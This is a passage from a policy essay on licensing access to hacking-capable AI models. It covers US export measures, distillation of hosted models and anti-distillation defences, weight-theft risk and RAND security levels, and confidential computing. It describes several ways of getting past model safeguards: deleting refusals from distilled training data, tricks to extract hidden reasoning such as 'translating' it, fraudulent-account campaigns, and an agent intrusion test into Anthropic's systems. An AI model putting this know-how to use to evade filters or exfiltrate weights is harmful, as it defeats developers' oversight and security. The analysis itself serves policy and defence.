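On 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a different arrangement. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to test how good a new model is at hacking, and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else. After that, they work with officials to choose trusted partners, who get it early.

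Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order does not define "trusted partner" or say how long early access lasts or when everyone else may use the model. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and does not plan to publish it.

Trump's order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such a requirement exists in practice. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had allowed OpenAI to release the model widely. Kessler's testimony supports that reading of the system as de facto licensing. When asked what would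 make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know the export bureau has "tools at our disposal".

That description of the pressure is fair, but such pressure is a poor substitute for a licensing law. It depends on companies believing that the government would send another letter like the one of 12 June and that a court would uphold it. It also falls on developers, who decide when to release a model, and affects users only through the lists of trusted partners.

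Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework lets companies submit closed models for review but does not restrict open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. The administration has considered other tools for those models, including trade blacklists and limits on which American companies may host them. In both the 2025 rule and the 2026 framework, American officials left published weights unrestricted and focused on models that a company still held.

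### What Congress would have to add

The government already has some power over who uses a hosted model. It can control the export of weights, and it can bar sanctioned people and companies from many services. Export law also lets the Commerce Department regulate what Americans do to help foreign military intelligence services, even when no goods or technology are transferred, so a developer that knowingly sold one of them access would need a licence. The department could also publish a rule on the most capable models. Mayer Brown suggests using the department's temporary category for new technologies, so that every developer would at least know the limits. Such a rule would still not settle whether using a model remotely is an export.

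None of these powers amounts to a general licence for users. An American penetration tester who wants to use Mythos 5 needs Anthropic's approval, but no federal law requires them to get the government's. The Controlled Substances Act, by contrast, applies to a pharmacist in Ohio even if the drugs never cross a border.

To license users properly, Congress would have to let the government regulate remote use in its own right, as the House bill does. It would also have to cover Americans, which neither bill does and export law is badly suited to do. A law aimed at hacking would need to specify which abilities make a model subject to it, and require applicants to answer questions about their work and security rather than their nationality. Anthropic and OpenAI already ask such questions, so Congress could adopt much of their vetting and add penalties for people who evade it.

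The law would also need a fair procedure. The 12 June letter came without published criteria, and Kessler told Congress that the export bureau did not have to consult other departments before sending it, although it must for an ordinary licence application. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time over its designation as a supply-chain risk, so many people suspected a grudge. In August a federal judge found that designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling shows why applicants would want written standards and a right of appeal, although it did not concern the export order.

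Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the letter arrived that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, and wants Congress to require disclosure, give companies access to the courts and perhaps keep a power to overrule the president. Both proposals are mainly about when a developer may release a model. A law on users would also have to let a rejected customer, such as a small security firm, appeal to someone other than the company that turned it down.

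## Can a model be copied through its own answers?

A customer can use a hosted model's answers to train another model that has some of the same abilities, though the answers don't reveal the original model's weights. This is called distillation. It gets around user licensing more permanently than a stolen login does, because the new model's owner can run it without anyone's permission, even after the developer bans the accounts that collected the answers.

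Distillation is also a routine way for developers to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

### How it works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student. The student is normally a trained model, often one with released weights, so it can already follow instructions and write code.

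Suppose a company wants its student to get better at repairing security flaws. It chooses prompts, such as several thousand flawed programs, each with an instruction to find and fix the flaw. It sends these to the teacher through an API and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones, such as repairs that fail to stop a test attack, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. At each point in a saved answer, the student receives the prompt and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher wrote more likely.

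The number that training tries to reduce is the loss. If the company has only the teacher's text, the loss for one answer is:

L(text) = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, cₜ is the prompt plus the answer before that position, and q is the probability the student assigns to the token. The loss is zero if the student assigns probability 1 to every token in the teacher's answer, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

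A developer that distils its own model can also see p, the probability that the teacher gave to each token it might have written. The loss then compares the two models' probabilities for every token v in the vocabulary:

L(probabilities) = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) log [p(v | cₜ) / q(v | cₜ)]

For example, after the words "the function copies the input without checking its", a teacher might give "length" a probability of 70%, "size" 25% and "type" 5%. The saved text contains only "length", so a student trained on it can't learn that "size" was a reasonable alternative and "type" a poor one. But if the company collects the answer many times, "size" will appear in about a quarter of the copies. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation more expensive without preventing it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) dates distillation from probabilities to 2015, when researchers used it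 on image classifiers, and distillation from text to 2016.

### Why distillers want the reasoning

Leading models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and Anthropic shows customers only a summary of this reasoning. An answer alone doesn't show a model trained on it how to reach that answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a set of school maths problems. After training on questions and answers alone, it solved 3% of the problems. After training on the reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, it solved 52 to 55%. It also learned a useful amount from summaries of the reasoning, though less than from the full text.

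Anthropic found a smaller difference on a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Distillers can also try to reconstruct the missing reasoning. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a model that generates plausible reasoning from a finished answer. When its developers applied it to GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed model, a student trained on the reconstructed reasoning scored 6 to 9 points higher on two maths tests than one trained on the answers alone.

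Records of tool use are valuable for the same reason. A hacking agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, perhaps hundreds of times. The full record shows a student how the teacher recovers from a failed command, which a final report would leave out.

A student trained to copy these records soon makes a mistake that the teacher never made, and then it has no example to follow. *CT0* (2026), a project to train a small model for offensive security, avoids this by letting the student make its own attempts and comparing its probabilities with the teacher's at every step. Customers of a hosted model generally can't make this comparison because they don't get the teacher's probabilities, but they can get part of the benefit by having the student consult the hosted model during training. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained only to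 imitate the teacher's responses scored 55.4 on a set of long tasks, while students that learned from scores on their own attempts reached 59.8.

### An imitation with gaps

Someone who steals the weights has the same model as the developer, while a distiller has a different one, often of another size and design. The distilled model resembles the teacher only in what it learned from the collected answers, so it may do well on topics the prompts covered and badly just outside them. A small student also can't learn everything from its teacher. On a harder set of maths problems, the Llama model in *The Distillation Game* scored only 12 to 16% with the teachers' reasoning, barely above the 11% it scored without it.

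Safeguards are among the things lost when a model is copied through its answers. A filter on Anthropic's servers is not copied into the student model, and a distiller who wants a model that never refuses can delete refusals from the training answers.

A chemist can work out how to make an exact copy of a drug by analysing one tablet, but someone distilling a model, which means training another model on its answers, needs thousands of answers or more and still gets an approximation. Developers therefore have a chance to notice the answers being collected. This makes metering useful here, though it is of little use for tracking copies of the weights.

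### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

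By September the numbers were much larger. The table gives the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each company in its two reports.

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
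| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge, showed them its answers, and kept copies for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors.

Anthropic competes with these companies and cites distillation as a reason for the export controls it supports. Its counts are still fairly good evidence, because the exchanges took place on its own servers, but it has much less direct evidence of what the answers contributed to the finished models. The newsletter Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can help a developer catch up quickly in an area where it lacks its own training methods, but that most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing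 data. Researchers also disagree about how much reasoning ability comes from distillation and how much from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that experiments comparing the two have given conflicting results.

### Kimi K3 and the US government

In a memo on 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that distillation lets them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to the security association ASIS International, the administration planned to share information with American developers and help them coordinate,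 and was exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable.

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its new open-weight model, Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Outside researchers objected that he had given no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

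A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June, three days before the export order took it offline, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have had about 17 days of access, spread over five weeks. That is too little time to build K3 from scratch, so Xia's reply is a good argument against the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable. It is a weaker argument against the claim that Moonshot used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished model, which can take far less time.

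In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the charge. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies, calls distillation the core of their strategy, and says that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. The agencies do not show how they know this. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, though both came out later that year. Anthropic's own September report says Moonshot mainly targeted Claude Opus models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. The evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers in bulk is therefore much stronger than the evidence that K3 owes its abilities to Fable.

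### What 16 million answers cost

If the 16 million answers in the February campaigns averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens and cost $4 million at Mythos Preview's listed price of $125 per million output tokens. The campaigns used cheaper models, so this estimate is too high for that many tokens. On the same assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $38 million.

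The $4 million leaves out the prompts, which would add $800,000 if they were as long as the answers. In agent work they can be much longer, because the software sends the growing record of the task back to the model at each step. The figure also leaves out the resellers' charges, the chips and staff needed for training, and the useless answers. Most importantly, it leaves out the student, the capable model a company needs to start with. Some distillers, however, pay less than the list price by using stolen keys.

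Even several times $4 million would be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. The price of tokens will not stop a well-funded company, although catching up costs far more in total than buying the answers.

### How much hacking ability transfers

The clearest controlled experiment is in cyber defence. In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,034 working vulnerabilities into 80 real software projects and had a teacher model try to deal with them. They trained student models of three sizes on only the runs that passed an automatic check, then tested how often each student could patch real vulnerabilities from other projects' histories.

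| Student | Before training | GPT-5.4-mini as teacher | Gemma 4 31B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 72.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0% | 9.3% | 10.7% |

The largest student nearly matched GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 74.0%. But the same student gained 6.7 points by training on its own successful runs, without a stronger teacher. Nearly half of its 14.7-point gain may therefore come from practice on checked examples, which a developer can produce without anyone else's model. The two smaller students stayed far behind whichever teacher they had. GPT-5.4-mini was also a fairly modest teacher, so matching it is much easier than matching Mythos.

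Lbath and colleagues tested patching, which uses some of the same skills as attack but does not require a working exploit. Experiments from 2025 come closer to attack by using "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on successful runs from two other models, and the trained model solved an average of 31.9% of the test challenges. With runs from only one teacher, it solved 29.4% or 31.3%, depending on the teacher, so a distiller may benefit from using several. The teachers solved many of the training challenges only once in 12 attempts, which suggests that good examples are scarce for the hardest challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reduces the need for live targets by having models generate realistic records of attacks that never took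 place. These results show that training on other models' work can teach contest-level hacking, but not that it can teach a student to build a complete exploit for a modern browser.

More worryingly, Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities, including cyber ones, even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student model learning general reasoning, which is useful for almost any task. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures in its report, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is.

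American and British government testers found Kimi K3 much weaker than leading American models on the hardest exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. If K3 was trained on Claude's answers, it would have had little exploit work to learn from, because Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, but the answers could still have made it strong at general programming.

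If that is right, filters protect a model's most dangerous skills from imitation as well as from direct misuse. But a model would also fail at the hardest tasks if it were less capable or if its developer had spent less on practising exploits, whether or not it learned from Claude. Anthropic's finding about unrelated exchanges is also some evidence against filters having this effect. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of the same student model on Claude's answers, with exploit work included for only one.

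There is better evidence that filters hinder distillation. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public records of vulnerabilities into hacking challenges and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Anthropic says that its safeguards degraded the results and Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One developer's filters can therefore protect its own model without preventing a distiller from learning much the same thing from another developer's model.

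### Countermeasures and who pays for them

Anthropic bans suspicious accounts that fail its identity checks. It also looks for signs that many accounts belong to one organisation, such as thousands of near-identical prompts on one narrow skill. A per-account limit does little against a network that can spread its requests over 20,000 accounts.

Hiding the reasoning took several attempts. Claude's API used to return a coded reference in place of the full reasoning, so that the customer's software could continue a conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Users with accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit earlier parts of a conversation with Anthropic's newest models, which blocks one common way of making a model reveal its reasoning. Filters catch other tricks, such as asking Claude to "translate" its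 reasoning into another language.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that these methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The figure can cover only the campaigns that Anthropic knows about, and a company that bought its transcripts from a data vendor would be hard to count.

Defenses against distillation also burden honest users. 许 reports that some developers had to change their software, and that Anthropic has again begun charging for requests that its most accurate filters block. Those filters wrongly block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, but a business that sends a million requests could still pay for several hundred that were blocked. Customers who see only a summary also find it harder to check how Claude reached a conclusion. Anthropic has lost revenue too, by turning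 away trillions of tokens' worth of paid business from distillers.

Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewords a model's reasoning so that people can still follow it but student models trained on it learn less. A 32-billion-parameter student's score on a maths competition fell from 54.2 to 46.8. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also lowered students' scores by rewriting good reasoning after the teacher model had produced it, but telling the teacher to write less instructive reasoning had almost no effect.

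The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is risky in security work because, if the developer suspects the wrong customer, a defender could receive a slightly worse patch and have no reason to doubt it. Anthropic has already had to apologise for using safeguards on Fable 5 that users couldn't see. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), it called them "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should know what safeguards are in place. An open refusal is more honest, and it lets a defender know to look for help elsewhere.

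### Could a licensed user do it?

A licensed user is best placed to distil hacking skills, because approval removes the filters that block exploit work for other users. Anthropic said in February that security research programmes were among the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It has since tightened the checks on those programmes.

Bulk collection is easy to spot in a tier with few users. To gather 16 million exchanges in a year, a firm with Anthropic's limit of 75 Red Team users would need about 850 exchanges per user every working day. With the Specialized limit of 25, it would need about 2,560. Automated agents can produce that many, but the total would be unusually high for a firm of that size. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This is encouraging, though distillers may have found the generally available models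 easier to reach.

Keeping numbers small protects much less against someone who wants to copy one narrow skill. Lbath and colleagues got their gains from about a thousand vulnerabilities and trained each student model on a single chip. If 75 testers each saved two successful runs a day, their firm would have 37,500 within a year. Anthropic would see no unusual prompts or volume, because the firm would be using the model as it had said it would. Even if nobody planned to copy the model at the start, an employee could sell the saved runs later, and the trade in transcripts shows that some developers would buy them.

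Contracts can forbid copying a model through its answers, but the training happens on the customer's own machines, where Anthropic can't watch it. If somebody releases the copy, Anthropic might recognise its own model's habits in it and then search its records for the customer whose work most resembles the training data. It would have the fewest records on customers who are exempt from data retention.

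## What changes if the weights are stolen or placed with a customer?

Someone who copies a model's weight files has the model itself, rather than the imitation a distiller gets. A developer can also choose to install a model outside its own servers, for example at a cloud company or a government laboratory. Unlike when weights are stolen, the developer can then choose who holds them and set conditions, much as the government does when it registers a pathogen laboratory.

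### What a thief gets

A stock count would not reveal the theft of model weights, just as it would not reveal the theft of a few cells from a vial. But a pathogen thief has to keep a culture alive and avoid catching the disease, while someone who steals weights needs only a disk to store them and can make perfect copies.

A developer keeps almost none of the five functions of custody over a stolen copy. The thief decides who may use it and can run it offline, where the developer can't read the requests. The developer's filters run on its own servers, so they don't protect the stolen copy, and the thief can train away the model's refusals. Nobody can count the copies. Closing an account doesn't cut off access, and a court that ordered a known thief to delete the files couldn't be sure that no other copy existed.

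The law helps more with stolen weights than with leaked exploits. Knowingly possessing a stolen trade secret is generally a crime under the US Economic Espionage Act, so police don't have to wait for an attack. They would still have to find the files, and a thief abroad may be working for the government that would have to make the arrest.

### What still limits the thief

The thief needs somewhere to run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, but the open-weight model Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's information page, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (essentially the weights), stored at four bits each. That comes to 1.4 terabytes, which should all fit in the chips' fast memory for the model to run at a useful speed. The page lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as suitable. Eight of these chips have about 2.3 terabytes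 of memory in total, so one server is enough, and it costs several hundred thousand dollars.

Most lone hackers could not afford that, though they could rent a server. It is a small sum for a government or a large criminal group, and very small compared with the cost of developing such a model. Running costs are also modest. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put them at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the leading models of the time. A thief who wanted to attack thousands of targets at once would need many more servers.

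The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights, because many more employees know it and an engineer can memorize it. The thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the files.

A stolen model gets no updates from its developer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and by December was offering vetted customers Mythos 5.2. A copy of Mythos Preview stolen in the spring would still write exploits as well as it did then, but defenders with newer models would have found and fixed some of the flaws it could use. A skilled thief could reduce this disadvantage by training the copy further.

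### How long it takes to copy a model

Weights are large, and this gives the developer some protection. The time needed to send them out over a network is:

time = (number of parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bits sent per second

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. The real files are slightly larger because the format also stores a scaling number for each small block of weights.

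| Rate at which data can leave | Time to copy 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 19 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.1 hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 14 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 3.8 years |

At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy the weights in one evening. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, copying them would take nearly four years, giving the security team much longer to notice. No stock count would reveal the theft, but the cap makes it detectable as unusual outgoing traffic. In this respect weights are easier to guard than pathogens, because a small fraction of a model's weights is close to useless, while a few cells are enough to start a culture.

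Anthropic described a preliminary version of such limits in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections known as ASL-3. It hoped to eventually lower the limits enough that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of its network. It also said it might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world.

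But a hosted model's answers also have to leave the data centre. A token of English text is about four bytes, so a gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens. If Claude's answers in its 151 million exchanges with Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to about 13 gigabytes a day, and Alibaba was only one of Claude's users. At Mythos Preview's listed price, 250 million output tokens sell for about $31,000, so a developer that limited a data centre to sending out one gigabyte a day could earn at most about $11 million a year from its answers.

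A developer can partly avoid this problem by setting a very low output limit on the machines that store weights and a higher one on those that answer customers. But the machines that answer customers also hold a copy, and a thief who controlled one could try to disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Given the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different models, because a tight cap is much more practical for a model with a few dozen vetted customers than for one with millions.

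A network limit also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold 1.4 terabytes, so the developer must control who can reach the files. Under Anthropic's system, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. A two-person rule suits weights better than it suits pathogens, because the second person reviews a written request rather than watching for small hand movements.

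### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report is still the usual reference for judging how well a developer protects its weights. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

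| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Sweeps for hidden devices, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into hardware, no personal devices near the weights |
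| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but not about the top ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

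Developers don't publish their RAND security levels, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The best indication of Anthropic's level is its account of its ASL-3 standard. The standard is meant to protect weights against criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups, but not against sophisticated insiders, employees working for a foreign state, or nation-state attackers. That target corresponds to about SL3 on RAND's scale.

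Anthropic wrote that description 11 months before it announced Mythos Preview, and may have improved its defences considerably since. But states are among the thieves most able to afford the hardware, and the standard did not cover their targeted attacks. Work on the top security level is still early. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first version, and RAND had warned that some of the measures could take years to put in place.

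### Two incidents in October 2026

On 30 September, an OpenAI security team swept a conference room where executives often discussed confidential research and strategy, and found a hidden recording device plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged the engineer with using a device to intercept conversations. They did not explain in the complaint what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

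RAND lists sweeps for hidden devices as an SL3 measure, and this one found the device within days of its installation. Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that OpenAI then restricted the suspect's access to its systems and parts of the office, but that the suspect allegedly got back into the room on 5 October to look for the device. A camera that OpenAI had added recorded the visit.

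RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some of the techniques behind a model. A microphone could therefore pick up these ideas, though it couldn't collect 1.4 terabytes of weights. The loss would be serious for OpenAI, but a rival that learned the techniques would still have to pay for training before it had a finished model.

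On 26 October the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was testing under a programme that lets outsiders look for weaknesses and report them. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

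Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said it had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its tests. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

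If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its weights held. That is only partly reassuring, because the public accounts don't show that the agents tried to reach the weights. Internal messages could also help a real attacker work out which employees to deceive or bribe. Requiring a second person's approval helps here, since the attacker would have to fool two people.

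There is no publicly confirmed case of someone breaking into a leading developer's systems and stealing a frontier model's weights. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft may also go unnoticed, since copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

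### When an approved holder leaks the weights

Weights of leading models have leaked, but from people who were allowed to have them. By 2024, RAND had counted one clear case and arguably a second. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

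Meta's scheme was a simple form of user licensing, in which it checked applicants and then gave them weights they could copy freely. Refusing further applicants after the leak would have achieved little because the files were already public. A pharmacist can withstand many small diversions because each involves a limited number of pills, but one dishonest licensee is enough to release a model to everyone. A developer that places weights with others therefore needs to choose very few holders or prevent them from making usable copies.

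### Weights at cloud companies

More than one company may hold a copy of even a restricted model. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners through its own API and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. When a model runs on a cloud company's machines, that company has physical custody of a copy, and the developer relies on the company's physical security, staff and software to protect it.

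Placing a model's weights with an outside host resembles a transfer between two registered laboratories. Under ASL-3, Anthropic requires outside partners to have security equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders, access logs and approval before anyone deploys a model. These are private terms, and no government inspector makes unannounced checks. Large cloud companies may well have better security than an AI developer, but each additional host adds administrators and technicians, and a thief needs to bribe only one of them.

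Monitoring also becomes more complicated. On Google's Agent Platform, a customer in the Cyber Verification Program must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. Between them, the developer and the cloud company can still refuse users and withdraw access, so licensing works if they agree on who does what.

### Weights at a classified site

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists there and at the two other US nuclear weapons laboratories were to share it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet.

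On such a network, OpenAI can't do much of what it does for ordinary customers, such as banning users or watching requests as they arrive, and new versions of the model have to come in by an approved route. The laboratory does these jobs instead. It already has guards and staff with security clearances, and it can keep its own record of who used the model and for what.

This arrangement most closely resembles a registered pathogen laboratory. The weights are at a known address, a government body vets the people who can reach them, and an employee who smuggled them out could go to prison. The isolated network removes a thief's easiest route, though someone could still carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive. RAND notes that capable attackers have breached air-gapped networks before.

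A nuclear weapons laboratory is an unusual customer, however, because the government paid for its security long before it had a model. A testing firm with six employees could not match that security, and a developer would have little reason to give the firm the weights when it could sell the firm hosted access.

### Encrypted weights on a customer's machine

Banks, hospitals and governments sometimes want a model in their own building so that their data never leaves it. The developer then wants to let the customer run the model but not copy its weights. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk or on their way across a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and whoever controls the machine could then read them.

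Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by keeping data protected during use. Part of the chip acts as a sealed area that the machine's own administrators can't look into. A developer could deliver a model this way:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the files, but not the key.
2. The customer's machine starts the developer's program inside the sealed area.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of that program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
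4. The developer's server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If the chip is genuine and nobody has altered the program, the server sends the decryption key into the sealed area.
5. The program decrypts the weights there and starts answering requests.

If this works, the developer keeps much of its custody. It can build filters, a list of approved users and a usage log into the program, and removing them changes the program's fingerprint, so the customer gets no key. Stray copies of the encrypted files hardly matter, because nobody can read them. The developer can count the machines that have received keys, which gives it a better inventory than it could have of stolen weights. It can also make each key expire and refuse to renew it, which comes close to recalling the model.

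The developer has less control at an isolated site. The machines there can't contact the developer's server, so someone has to deliver keys in person or the customer has to manage them. The developer can then withdraw permission only when the current key expires, and it sees the logs only if the customer hands them over.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. It has since become a commercial product. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models on servers in customers' own buildings, using NVIDIA chips with this protection.

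The main weakness of confidential computing here is that the customer has the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD systems use to prove they are genuine, and showed that this could also undermine the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips. Intel and AMD say they did not design their systems to stop this kind of physical attack. Confidential computing is therefore better at stopping a remote hacker, or a cloud administrator who can't open the server unnoticed, than a dishonest customer with the tools and time to tamper with it.

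A licence to hold encrypted weights shouldn't rely on the chip alone to protect them, just as pathogen regulators don't rely on freezer locks alone. It could require tamper-evident seals on the servers, approval of everyone who can open the servers, and surprise inspections, with criminal penalties for breaking a seal. No federal law sets up such a licence for model weights. Inspectors could probably manage a few hundred sites, since the select-agent programme, which regulates pathogens, oversees 230 organisations, but they would struggle if every bank and hospital wanted its own copy.

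## Can the users of released weights be licensed?

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer decides who holds them. Anyone can download the files without showing a licence, and the developer can't take them back. Licensing could still work if users needed something else that a known company controls, such as the chips to run the model. Users of the largest models often do, because few people own enough chips.

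### What the developer gives up

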